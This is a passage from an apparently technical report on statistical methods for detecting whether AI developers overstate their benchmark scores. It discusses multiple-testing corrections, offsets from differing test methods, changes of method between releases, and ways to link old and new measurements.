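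The maximum with a Bonferroni correction can flag individual developers as well as test the global null. It flags any developer whose own evidence reaches 100, and the chance of flagging even one accurate developer is at most 5%. The overview *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* warns that this correction may be too strict when comparing hundreds of surgeons, and recommends controlling the false discovery rate instead. This is the average share of flagged units that are flagged wrongly, counted as zero when none are flagged.

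*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) proposes a method called e-BH. It ranks the *K* e-values from highest to lowest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th e-value is at least *K*/(*k*α), and selects the developers with the top *k* e-values as biased. With five developers and a 5% limit on the false discovery rate (α = 0.05), the thresholds are 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and 20. The limit holds no matter how the e-values depend on each other. One of the paper's examples is a search for skilful traders, whose results all depend on the same market, much as developers' gaps may depend on the same evaluator.

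Suppose the five developers' e-values are 60, 45, 40, 2 and 0.5. The Bonferroni rule flags nobody. e-BH flags the first three, because the third e-value is above the threshold of 33.3. A method by Vovk and Wang flags only the first. It replaces each e-value with the lowest average of any group that includes it. For the first developer, that group is its own e-value and the two lowest, which average 20.8, just above the threshold of 20. Like the Bonferroni rule, this method limits the chance of flagging any accurate developer to 5%.

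The false discovery rate is a weaker protection. If every list contained three names, a 5% limit would allow 15% of lists to wrongly include one accurate developer. That might be acceptable for deciding whom to retest, but not for a public accusation. The usual objection to stricter methods matters less with five developers than with hundreds of surgeons. e-BH often makes fewer errors than its limit allows, and *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes this as a drawback because it reduces power. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) presents a general principle for improving such methods.

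The choice of method made a substantial difference in *Identifying unusual performance in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units*, which covers 2000 to 2010. Without a correction, 15 units were flagged as having unusual death rates, nine high and six low. With a 5% false discovery rate, only seven remained, all high, and the Bonferroni limits were stricter still.

e-BH can also withdraw a name for reasons unrelated to that developer. In the example, if the third developer's next gap is −0.3, its evidence falls from 40 to 30. The other e-values haven't changed, but none of the five now meets its threshold, so e-BH names nobody. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that gathering more data should never cost an analyst an earlier finding.

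Using the highest value each developer's evidence has reached would keep names on the list, but it can break the error limit when the evidence is dependent. Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed an example in which the false discovery rate was about 1.08 times the limit, or 5.4% instead of 5%. Adjusters restore the limit, but they noticeably reduced power in simulations. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) explains that e-BH also requires evidence that remains valid when the analyst watches all the developers together.

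The Bonferroni rule avoids both problems. Each accurate developer has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, whatever happens to the others, so a name can stay on the list permanently.

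## Can pooling tell bias from a difference in test method?

Pooling doesn't remove a shared offset, so a pooled gap can be well above zero even if every developer reports honestly. Whether the gap indicates bias depends on how much of it the difference between the two sides' test methods could explain.

### An average gap of 5 points

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compares 194 matched pairs of developer and outside scores on 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese developers. Sam Donahue, a SPAR fellow, made the comparison.

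Donahue started with about 7,700 scores from Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI, and LLM Stats, which collects scores from developers' papers and announcements. The sources often use different names for the same model or benchmark, so a language model matched them. *How We Built This* explains that Donahue then graded the pairs by comparability. A pair is Gold if the model, benchmark version and test method all match, Silver if one of these is uncertain, and Bronze if the methods are known to differ. Donahue discarded pairs with different models or benchmarks, and flagged gaps more than three standard deviations from the benchmark's average.

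The check on test methods is probably the weakest. Software compares the settings if both sides published them, and otherwise a language model judges whether they match. Reuel and colleagues found that developers rarely publish their settings, so the language model must often have been guessing. Donahue says verified pairs passed all three checks, which would make all 194 Gold, but the website doesn't say how many pairs have each grade or give an average for Gold pairs alone. That average would be very useful, because if the gap shrank as the match improved, differences in method would be a likely cause.

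This is a fellowship project, and there is no sign that it has been peer reviewed. Donahue refers readers to a full paper, with an audit of 27 methodological problems, but it doesn't seem to be publicly available. The website is also inconsistent. The home page gives a *p*-value of 0.29 for the difference between US and Chinese developers, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13. The numbers of models (447 or 449) and benchmarks (291 or 350) also differ between the two pages. On the methodology page, Donahue calls the +0.2 gap for MiMo-V2-Flash typical of the mean, but the home page and *About This Project* both give the mean as +5.0, which is 25 times as large.

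The interval implies a standard error of about 0.8 points, so with 194 pairs the individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If chance error were 4 points, as on a 200-question test, about 10 points of real variation would remain. The distribution also has a long tail of large positive gaps, so a typical pair may have a gap well below 5 points.

Comparing scores from different versions of a model could produce such a tail. If a developer reports a score for its model's highest reasoning setting and the outside score comes from a lower one, the gap will be positive even if both scores are accurate. Donahue's audit lists a bias towards reasoning models in the choice of variants among its most serious problems.

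The interval may also be too narrow, because pairs on the same benchmark can share an offset. If these offsets varied across the 15 benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval would widen to about +2 to +8, which still excludes zero.

The comparison between countries is much less informative. With 97 pairs from each country, a simple comparison of averages would have 80% power only if the true difference were more than 4 points. The result is compatible with no difference, but also with a noticeably larger average gap for developers in one country.

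### Why the gap is smaller on GPQA Diamond

The pooled gap for Epoch AI's eight models on GPQA Diamond was +0.7 points. The two averages differ by 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

One probable reason is that GPQA Diamond is easy to run in much the same way everywhere. It consists of fixed questions with four possible answers, and testers choose little more than the prompt and a few settings. Tests in which a model uses tools to complete a task involve many more choices. This leaves more room for innocent differences in method, but also for a developer to choose methods that favor its own model, so a larger gap on such tests would fit either explanation.

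The pooled gap also depends heavily on which models are included. Epoch AI took the best performer from each developer, which left out an earlier model with a large gap, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for that model, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to test settings, while noting that testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are). Adding this model to the other eight would raise the pooled gap from +0.7 to +1.5 points, though that isn't a fair correction, because it adds a model for its large gap.

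Outside testers may also make gaps smaller without meaning to. Epoch AI explains that testers who rely on other companies to run a model have to experiment a lot to reproduce known scores. A tester will look for a fault if a score is far below the developer's, but has no reason to if the scores match. If testers correct their setup only when their score differs from the developer's, the final scores will agree too closely. A tester can avoid this by choosing the setup in advance and publishing the first complete result alongside any later correction.

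### How far test methods move scores

Epoch AI has measured some of these effects and collected others from developers:

| What changes | Test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature, for OpenAI's gpt-oss | GPQA Diamond | 74% to 80% |
| Scaffold, for GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 points |
| Scaffold, for Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 points |
| OpenAI's newer programming interface instead of the standard one | SWE-bench Verified | up to 3 points, according to OpenAI |
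| MiniMax's own interface instead of the standard one | tau-bench | 23 points, according to MiniMax |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, and tau-bench tests how well a model serves simulated customers. The differences on GPQA Diamond weren't statistically significant, and Epoch AI found similar variation when it repeated the test with the same setup. The scaffold effects are much larger. In a separate review of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI concluded that the scaffold determines performance as much as the model's raw capabilities do.

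Even the questions can differ. Because of technical difficulties, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. If a model scored 70% on those 477 and would have failed the other 23, it would have scored about 67% on the full set.

A model's score can also depend on which company runs it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and many companies sell access to the same one. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and found that every model's results varied by provider. Some providers cut replies short, returned empty ones or rejected requests. One ignored the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed the same on low, medium and high. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally avoids doing.

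These faults and strict grading usually lower a score, and they affect outside testers more than a developer that runs its own model. On Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond test, three older models scored 13 to 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they didn't put their answers in the required format. An honest developer's scores should therefore be somewhat higher on average than outside testers' scores, and an analyst who assumes an average gap of zero is likely to find bias too often.

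The faults also don't affect all developers equally. *How far behind are open models* suggests that testers may use outside providers for Chinese open models to keep test questions secret, which could lower those models' scores and make the Chinese developers' gaps look larger. Epoch AI also found that providers served a newer model noticeably worse than an established one. Since such faults tend to disappear over time, retesting a model a few months after release would show how much of its gap came from them.

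Some offsets are deliberate. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety tests every model with the same simple scaffold to make the comparison fair. A developer that uses a scaffold designed for its own model will probably report a higher score, and so will most of its competitors. Offsets can also change over time. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded the scaffold, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model can process. That would have narrowed the gap between developers' scores and Epoch AI's without any change in how developers report.

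### The limit set by a shared offset

Suppose every gap contains the same offset. The analyst subtracts a best guess of its size, and *w* is the standard error of that guess. If *s* is the chance error in each gap, τ is the real variation between releases and *R* is the number of releases, then

squared error of the pooled gap = (*s*² + τ²)/*R* + *w*²

The first term comes from the random-effects calculation and shrinks as releases accumulate. The second term does not shrink, because the analyst makes the same error in every gap. The analyst can subtract an offset of known size, however large, so the offset limits the test only to the extent that its size is uncertain.

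For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the smallest detectable bias is 2.49 times the square root of this total. With *s* = 3 and τ = 2, it is:

| Releases | *w* = 0 | *w* = 1 point | *w* = 2 points | *w* = 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 points | 5.1 points | 6.7 points | 8.7 points |
| 16 | 2.2 points | 3.3 points | 5.5 points | 7.8 points |
| 64 | 1.1 points | 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 7.5 points |
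| No limit | 0 | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | 7.5 points |

When *w* is 2 points, pooling cannot reliably reveal a bias below about 5 points, however many releases it includes. Going from 16 releases to 64 lowers the smallest reliably detectable bias by less than half a point, while halving *w* with the same 16 releases lowers it by more than 2 points.

For agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to work through a task, *w* may be far higher. If an analyst knew only that the developer's scaffold added between 0 and 15 points, with every value equally likely, the best guess would be 7.5 points and *w* would be 4.3. The smallest detectable bias would then be almost 11 points, no matter how many releases the analyst pooled.

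If the analyst ignores the offset, pooling more releases produces more false alarms. If *w* is 2 points but the analyst assumes it is zero, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate finds bias in about 14% of honest developers after 4 releases, 25% after 16 and 36% after 64. The rate approaches 50% because, with enough data, the test detects any positive offset, and half of all offsets are positive if the best guess is right on average.

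Donahue's average of +5.0 is significantly above zero only if *w* is less than about 2.9 points. If outside scores are typically 2 points too low, for example because of faults at providers, that limit falls to about 1.7. Donahue's data come from several benchmarks and at least two outside bodies, so some differences in method should average out, but faults that lower outside scores on most benchmarks would not. The comparison is good evidence that developers' published scores are higher than outside ones, but much weaker evidence that developers exaggerate.

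### Rerunning the developer's setup

The outside body can reduce *w* most directly by using exactly the same setup as the developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, partly did this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI ran the open-weight model from Z.ai, a Chinese company, on CAISI's own servers with the recommended settings, and reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test. For three other mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. An outside body that used its own prompt on tests like these could find a gap as large as Donahue's average even if Z.ai had reported its results accurately.

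An exact rerun can detect a wrong number or a lucky run that the developer chose to publish. But it also copies anything generous in the setup, such as a lenient grader, so the gap between the reported score and the rerun score doesn't include that part of the bias. Running the model with both the developer's setup and a neutral one shows how much the setup adds. Suppose a developer reports 80%, and an outside body gets 78% with the developer's setup and 73% with its own neutral one. Of the 7-point gap between 80% and 73%, 5 points come from the setup and 2 remain unexplained. Running competitors' models with the developer's setup would then show whether it raises every score by about 5 points or mainly favours the developer's own model.

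A successful rerun also can't show whether the developer chose benchmarks that favor its model. CAISI (2026) reproduced the GPQA Diamond score that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro. The model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. But it performed like GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, on CAISI's own set, which included private tests. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look worse.

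DeepSeek may have chosen its benchmarks because its model scored well on them, or the model may be better at the skills they measure. Training on public test questions is another possible explanation, though its effects seem to vary between tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that all the models it examined had seen some of the problems in training, and that this helped them succeed. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that such exposure had inflated leading models' scores on AIME 2025. None of these explanations would produce a gap on GPQA Diamond, so pooling more matched pairs wouldn't distinguish between them.

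### Comparing individual answers

If both sides publish the result for every question, an analyst can look directly for the cause of a gap between their scores. On a 200-question test, a 5-point gap is a net difference of 10 questions. If the outside run has empty or cut-off replies on 8 questions that the developer's run got right, those faults account for 4 of the 5 points. If the replies are complete but the two sides graded similar answers differently, the grading rule is the more likely cause.

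Epoch AI publishes the model's replies and their grades for most of its tests, and blocks automated programs from reading them to keep the questions out of training data. Developers would need to publish the same information for others to compare the results. A regulator or a trusted outside body could also make the comparison privately, without exposing the questions.

### Control models

An analyst can estimate the offset from models whose developers have nothing to gain from a high score, such as university groups that publish models for research. If these developers also report scores 3 points above the outside body's, then 3 points of a company's gap probably come from the test method. The analyst would subtract the average gap for these models from the company's average gap.

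However, the controls' gaps are noisy too. With *s* = 3 and τ = 2, it takes 13 control releases to estimate the offset with a standard error of 1 point. That estimate applies to the company only if its offset is the same as the controls'. This is doubtful on agentic tests, because Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, and a university's model is likely to be weaker than a leading company's. Disinterested developers are also rare, since researchers want their models to look good too.

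Comparing outside bodies with each other is often easier, because they can test the same leading models and none of them has a product to sell. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and limit on the amount of text. An analyst who paired developers' scores only with CAISI's would therefore find a positive gap for most developers. Using several outside bodies helps if their errors are independent, but CAISI and Epoch AI both build their tests on Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, so they may share some errors.

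### Paired results on dangerous capabilities

Very few pairs of results on dangerous capabilities are numerically comparable. The UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, have both examined models that the developers also assessed, but they mostly use their own tasks and measures. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a 50% success rate. Subtracting a time horizon from a developer's percentage score on a hacking test would be meaningless.

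Often the developer's result is missing. CAISI measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its resistance to attacks that hijack it, and its refusal of dangerous requests, but Z.ai had reported no benchmark results in these areas. Reuel and colleagues similarly found that 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks were reported only by the developer, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks, where independent reporting was more common. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have ongoing relationships with outside evaluators and government institutes, but there were no known cases of outside bodies testing Chinese models before release.

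The virology test that Reed and colleagues describe comes closest to a usable pair. The gap for o3 is −15 points, with the sign reversed because the test measures a dangerous capability, so OpenAI's result was less reassuring than SecureBio's. But SecureBio used a harder version of the test, so the gap isn't good evidence that OpenAI was cautious.

Differences in testers' access to a model create another offset. CAISI tested the US models' capabilities with some safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. An outside body that can use only the public version will tend to get a lower score on a dangerous-capability test, which makes the developer's own low score look accurate even if the developer understated the danger.

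*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that independent bodies run all the benchmarks in a model's release report, and that developers also submit their internal tests to these bodies. The questions could stay private. If developers still published their own scores, we would have the matched pairs of developer and independent scores that are now missing for dangerous capabilities.

### Is better elicitation bias or skill?

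Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by improving its prompts or scaffold. A developer knows its model well and may be better at this than an outsider. MiniMax's 23-point improvement from using its own interface could be a real gain that outside testers miss when they use the standard one.

Whether a gap of this kind is bias depends on what the developer claims. If it claims that 80% is the most its model can achieve, and the model achieves 80% with the developer's scaffold, the claim is accurate and the outside score is too low. If it claims that its model beats a competitor's, but it spent months tuning its own model and an afternoon on the other, the comparison is biased even if both scores are real. A customer who will use the model with an ordinary scaffold also needs to know how much of the score depends on the developer's. Publishing the setup helps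 in all these cases, as with Z.ai's mathematics prompt, which let CAISI benefit from the developer's knowledge.

Dangerous-capability tests can separate skill from bias, because skill raises the developer's score on every test, whereas a developer that wants to look safe prefers a low score on these. Suppose a developer's better elicitation adds 3 points to its score on every test, and its bias shifts each score 2 points in the direction it prefers. On ordinary benchmarks, its score is 2 + 3 = 5 points above the outside score, a gap of +5. On dangerous-capability tests, its score is only 3 − 2 = 1 point above, which counts as a gap of −1 because a higher score makes the model look less safe. The average of the two gaps is the bias, 2, and half their difference is the elicitation advantage, 3. The same calculation removes from the bias estimate any other offset that lowers outside scores equally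 on both kinds of test.

This would work with few pairs. With *s* = 3 and τ = 2, 16 ordinary pairs and 4 dangerous-capability pairs would estimate the bias with a standard error of 1 point, enough to detect a bias of 2.5 points with 80% power. But this assumes that the bias and the offset are the same size on both kinds of test. If the two offsets typically differed by 4 points, that would add 2 points of uncertainty that more pairs could not remove, and the smallest detectable bias would again be about 5 points. Offsets can vary by more than that even within a single test. On the virology test, o3 scored 15 points lower on SecureBio's version than on OpenAI's, and o1 scored 24 points lower.

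## What happens when methods change between releases?

Most of the calculations so far assume that developers and outside bodies keep testing in the same way, but they rarely do so over the dozen or more releases that pooling needs. Developers switch to new benchmarks and rewrite their testing plans. Benchmark owners correct their questions, and outside bodies revise their calculations.

### How much changes

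Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. 38.5% appeared in only one release, and about half appeared in at most two. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in less than half of the announcements.

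These figures may overstate the turnover, because Baack and colleagues read announcements and not the longer model reports. A developer can stop highlighting a benchmark and still publish its score elsewhere. A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. The programming benchmark LiveCodeBench comes in dated versions, and when an announcement gave no date, the researchers had to infer the version from the model's release date.

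Four cases show what can happen to a series of gaps.

A developer can stop reporting a benchmark between releases. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company had done so, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a different set of programming problems. An analyst tracking OpenAI's gaps on SWE-bench Verified would get no new ones, whatever the earlier ones had shown.

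A benchmark's owner can correct it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a new version of this mathematics benchmark in June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 203 unchanged.

An outside body can revise its measurements. METR calculates time horizons by fitting a curve of success rate against task length. METR (2026) found that a penalty term in the calculation had made these curves too shallow. Removing it in March cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Developers don't usually report time horizons, so this revision didn't affect any gaps between developers' scores and outside scores, but any outside score could change in the same way. METR could recalculate its whole series because it had kept the result of every attempt, but an outsider can't do that with a developer's old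 scores.

Finally, developers revise their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and how they will respond to the results. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of these documents. Developers published accounts of what they had changed in eight of the revisions, but these accounts failed to identify 252 of the 392 material changes in those revisions (64%). Even if a vague mention of the kind of commitment that changed is counted, they missed 118 (30%). Across all 12 revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

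Language models did much of Zhu's coding, and no second person checked it independently. The models also disagreed about where a vague mention ends and a proper announcement begins, so the 64% is less certain than the 30%. Either figure is a problem for pooling, because analysts can't adjust for unannounced changes. In one revision, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold that gave "2x" as an example of faster AI research with one that had no number, so nobody could count results just below it any more.

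### What survives a change

Suppose that in each release the developer and the outside body use the same method as each other, even if it isn't the method they used last time. If the developer's reporting is unbiased, each gap still averages zero, so each release still provides a valid test. The analyst can go on multiplying the factors from Wald's test, using the standard error that applies to each benchmark. For a suspected bias of 2 points, three releases on three different benchmarks might give:

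| Release | Standard error | Gap | Factor | Running evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +3 | 1.56 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | +3 | 2.72 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4 | +4 | 1.45 | 6.2 |

The alarm level of 20 still limits false alarms to 5%. Sokolova and Sokolov recommend e-values for clinical trials that add or drop treatments partway through, provided that each bet depends only on past data. They advise researchers to record what they knew each time they looked at the data and which design changes it could prompt. Likewise, an analyst of reporting bias has to set the standard error for a new benchmark before seeing its gap.

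Pooling assumes that a single number describes the bias across all releases, and this assumption fails when methods change. Suppose a developer exaggerates by 4 points on an agentic benchmark, then moves to a multiple-choice test on which it doesn't exaggerate. After equally many releases on each, the average gap is +2 points, which is wrong for both. A customer who subtracted 2 points from the next multiple-choice score would turn an accurate score into one that is 2 points too low.

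The test also loses power. With a standard error of 3 points, three gaps of +4 raise the evidence to 7.4, and three gaps of zero on the new benchmark then reduce it to 3.8. If the evidence reaches 20, the analyst can conclude that the reporting was biased in at least one release, but not that it still is.

### When only one side changes

If only one side changes its method, the gap changes even if the developer reports exactly as before. For example, if an outside body adopted a scaffold that lowered its scores by 2 points, every gap from then on would be 2 points higher. This shared offset could eventually trigger an alarm even though the developer had done nothing wrong.

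Such a change can also hide a bias. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. If the corrections added 5 points to a model's score, a developer that had overstated its result on the old version by 5 points would appear accurate, because its figure would match an outside score on the new version.

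The best repair is to rerun the old models with the new method. If the outside body changed its method and the old models are still available, each rerun gives a new outside score to compare with the developer's original one. This helps only if the new method is at least as close to the developer's as the old one was. If the developer changed its method, only the developer can do the reruns in exactly the same way, unless it publishes its setup. When reruns aren't possible, the analyst has to assume how the parts of the series before and after the change are related.

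### Standardised gaps

An analyst can combine gaps from different benchmarks by first converting them to a common unit, most simply by dividing each gap by its standard error. The analyst then adds the results, divides by the square root of the number of releases, and finds bias if the answer exceeds 1.645. This is a valid test of "no bias" if both sides use the same method in each release. But it measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the bias. A gap of 2 points counts as 0.5 if the standard error is 4 and as 2 if the standard error is 1, so a longer test makes the same exaggeration look larger.

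Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of competing models' scores gives a more meaningful unit. If leading models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on one benchmark and 2 on another, a 2-point gap is 0.2 standard deviations on the first and 1 on the second, where it could lift a model past several competitors. The average of these scaled gaps describes the developer's bias only if the developer exaggerates by a similar amount, relative to the spread of competitors' scores, on every benchmark.

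A third option is to measure the bias in log-odds, which assumes that it is constant on that scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the scores of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A difference of 1 percentage point between models on MMLU corresponded to a difference of 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, but in log-odds the differences were almost the same size on both tests. A developer whose bias is constant in log-odds could therefore seem to become more dishonest after switching to the harder test if an analyst measures the bias in percentage points.

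### Bridge models

If the outside body changes its method and can't rerun most of the old releases, it can test a few other models with both methods. The average difference between each model's two scores estimates how much the change shifted the outside scores, and the analyst corrects the old gaps by that amount. Epoch AI has rescored some notable models on the new version of FrontierMath, and their old and new scores could be used for this estimate.

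With five bridge models and a chance error of 3 points in each score, the difference between one model's two scores has a standard error of √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points. The average of the five differences has a standard error of 4.2/√5 = 1.9 points. Every corrected gap contains the same error from this average, so adding more old releases doesn't reduce it.

This makes the old releases much less valuable. Suppose there are ten gaps from before the change and ten from after it, each with a standard error of 3 points:

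| How the analyst uses the old gaps | Standard error of the pooled gap |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.95 points |
| Corrects them and gives all 20 gaps equal weight | 1.16 points |
| Corrects them and gives them less weight | 0.87 points |

Correcting the old gaps and then taking a plain average of all the gaps is worse than discarding the old ones. With the best weights, the ten old releases provide as much evidence as two new ones. Even an unlimited number of old releases would provide only as much as two and a half new ones, because the analyst has just five bridge models for correcting the old gaps.

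More precise bridge measurements make the old releases much more useful. If the outside body ran the same questions several times with each method and reduced the chance error to 1 point, the correction would have a standard error of 0.6 points, and the ten old releases would provide about as much evidence as seven new ones. Running five models repeatedly is probably easier than waiting for five more releases.

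A bridge also assumes that the change moves every model's score by the same amount. METR's correction in March broke this assumption because it affected recent models more than earlier ones. In January, METR had also expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Costa compared the time horizons of seven models before and after that expansion. If one model's time horizon was twice another's on the old set, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new set (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6), so the new set widened the differences between weak and strong models.

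Costa points out that the regression treats the old measurements as exact. That tends to make the estimated slope too low, so the real stretch may be larger. However, the regression uses only seven models, and the lower end of the interval is close to what a constant shift would give.

If a new method stretches the differences between models by 20%, a constant correction will be 4 points off for a model that scores 20 points above the average of the bridge models. On an ordinary benchmark, an error of that size could easily be mistaken for reporting bias. Such errors are likely because the models that outsiders can still test with an old method are usually older and weaker than those in the latest releases.

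Small bridges are also bad at detecting the problem. Costa calculated that the two comparisons had 80% power only if the stretching was around 25%. A 10% stretch would still put the correction 2 points out for the same strong model, but detecting it would take about 23 to 31 models tested with both methods, assuming the same noise and range of abilities as in the existing comparisons. Costa therefore recommends choosing models that cover the full range of old scores and come from different families. A panel of seven well-spaced models might be more useful than one of 15 similar ones.

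A change of scaffold is particularly hard to correct for. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks, with 1 meaning complete agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the true value for the web-browsing benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 0.58. If a new scaffold helps some models and hurts others, no single correction will be right for all of them.

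### Linking benchmarks through questions

Two versions of a benchmark may have questions in common. An item response model, a method from educational testing, uses them to put both versions on one scale. In its simplest form, each model has an ability *a*, each question has a difficulty *q*, and the chance of a right answer is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*a* − *q*)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. To measure reporting bias, the analyst could estimate separate abilities for the same model from the developer's run and the outside run. The difference between the two abilities is the reporting gap, in log-odds.

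The 203 unchanged FrontierMath problems could link its two versions in this way. If both sides published their results for each problem, it would be even simpler to compare their scores on those problems alone. That would require only the results, although Epoch AI keeps most of the problems private and says that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it.

An item response model assumes that the shared questions are equally hard, relative to the other questions, for every AI model. If a developer has trained on some of the shared questions, they will be unusually easy for its models, and the link between the versions will be wrong for that developer. Costa also cites simulations in which item response models gave unstable results when the sample of AI models was small or contained many similar ones. A sample of leading AI models is likely to meet both conditions.

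Neither item response models nor hierarchical models can link data that have nothing in common. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* could compare nine agentic benchmarks because nine models appeared on all of them and the benchmarks shared some scaffolds. The paper notes that without such links, a hierarchical model still produces an estimate, but its priors can't supply the missing information.

Suppose a developer's gaps averaged +4 on an old benchmark with one outside body, and +1 on a new benchmark with another. The developer's bias may have fallen by 3 points, the offset between the two sides' methods may have fallen by 3, or both may have fallen by amounts that add up to 3. The gaps measure only the total change, so the division depends on the analyst's prior. If the prior allows both to change by similar amounts, the model will attribute 1.5 points to each. If it allows the offset to change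 three times as much as the bias, the model will attribute 2.7 points to the offset and 0.3 to the bias. Data from more releases would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not improve the division.

### Giving older releases less weight

An analyst who thinks that older gaps are still partly relevant can discount them. Medical researchers do this when they add data from earlier trials to a new one, usually with a power prior. This method takes the likelihood of the old data (their probability under each possible effect size) and raises it to a power between 0 and 1. *Information borrowing in phase II randomized dose-ranging clinical trials in oncology* explains that a power of 0 ignores the old data and a power of 1 pools them fully with the new.

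For gaps with normal errors, the power simply multiplies the weight of each old gap. Suppose a developer had ten releases with an average gap of +4 before a change of method and has had four with an average of zero since. If each gap has a standard error of 3 and the prior is otherwise flat, the result is:

| Power | Estimated bias | Standard deviation | Probability of a bias above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
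| 1 | +2.9 | 0.8 | more than 99.9% |
| 0.5 | +2.2 | 1.0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | +1.3 | 1.2 | 86% |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 50% |

The choice of power determines the conclusion, and these data give no good reason to choose 0.5 over 0.2. The power prior also assumes that the old and new gaps measure the same bias, and only gives the old ones less weight. *From priors to performance* (2026), a comparison of such methods, describes the power prior as sharing every parameter between the two datasets. Discounting therefore reduces the effect of an old offset but doesn't remove it.

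Other methods let the data influence the discount, so that old releases count for less if they disagree with new ones. *NP-LEAP* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, in draft guidance, prefers these methods to a fixed discount because they perform better when old and new data conflict. However, somebody still has to specify how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. With only four new releases, disagreement is also hard to distinguish from chance. And if a developer has become more or less honest, the method will discount the old data needed to show the change.

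Alt and Liu (2023), in *LEAP*, criticise the common methods for discounting all old data equally, even when only some of it is comparable to the current data. They propose separating the old observations that resemble the current ones from those that don't. For AI releases, the analyst often knows which are comparable without any statistics. If six of the ten old releases used the current benchmark version and four used an earlier one, it makes more sense to keep the six at full weight than to discount all ten equally.

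An exchangeability–nonexchangeability (EXNEX) model, which comes from trials that test one drug on several groups of patients, expresses the same kind of decision as a probability. As *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* explains, each group has some prior probability of belonging to a common pool and is otherwise analysed alone.

Suppose a developer's earlier releases suggest an average bias of +1 with a spread of 1 between releases. After a change of method, the next gap is +8 with a standard error of 3. If the release belongs to the pool, the estimated bias shrinks to +1.7. If it stands alone, with a wide prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 5, the estimate is +5.9. An analyst who began with a 90% probability that the release belongs to the pool would lower that to 79% and get an overall estimate of +2.6. An analyst who began at 50% would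 lower it to 29% and get +4.7.

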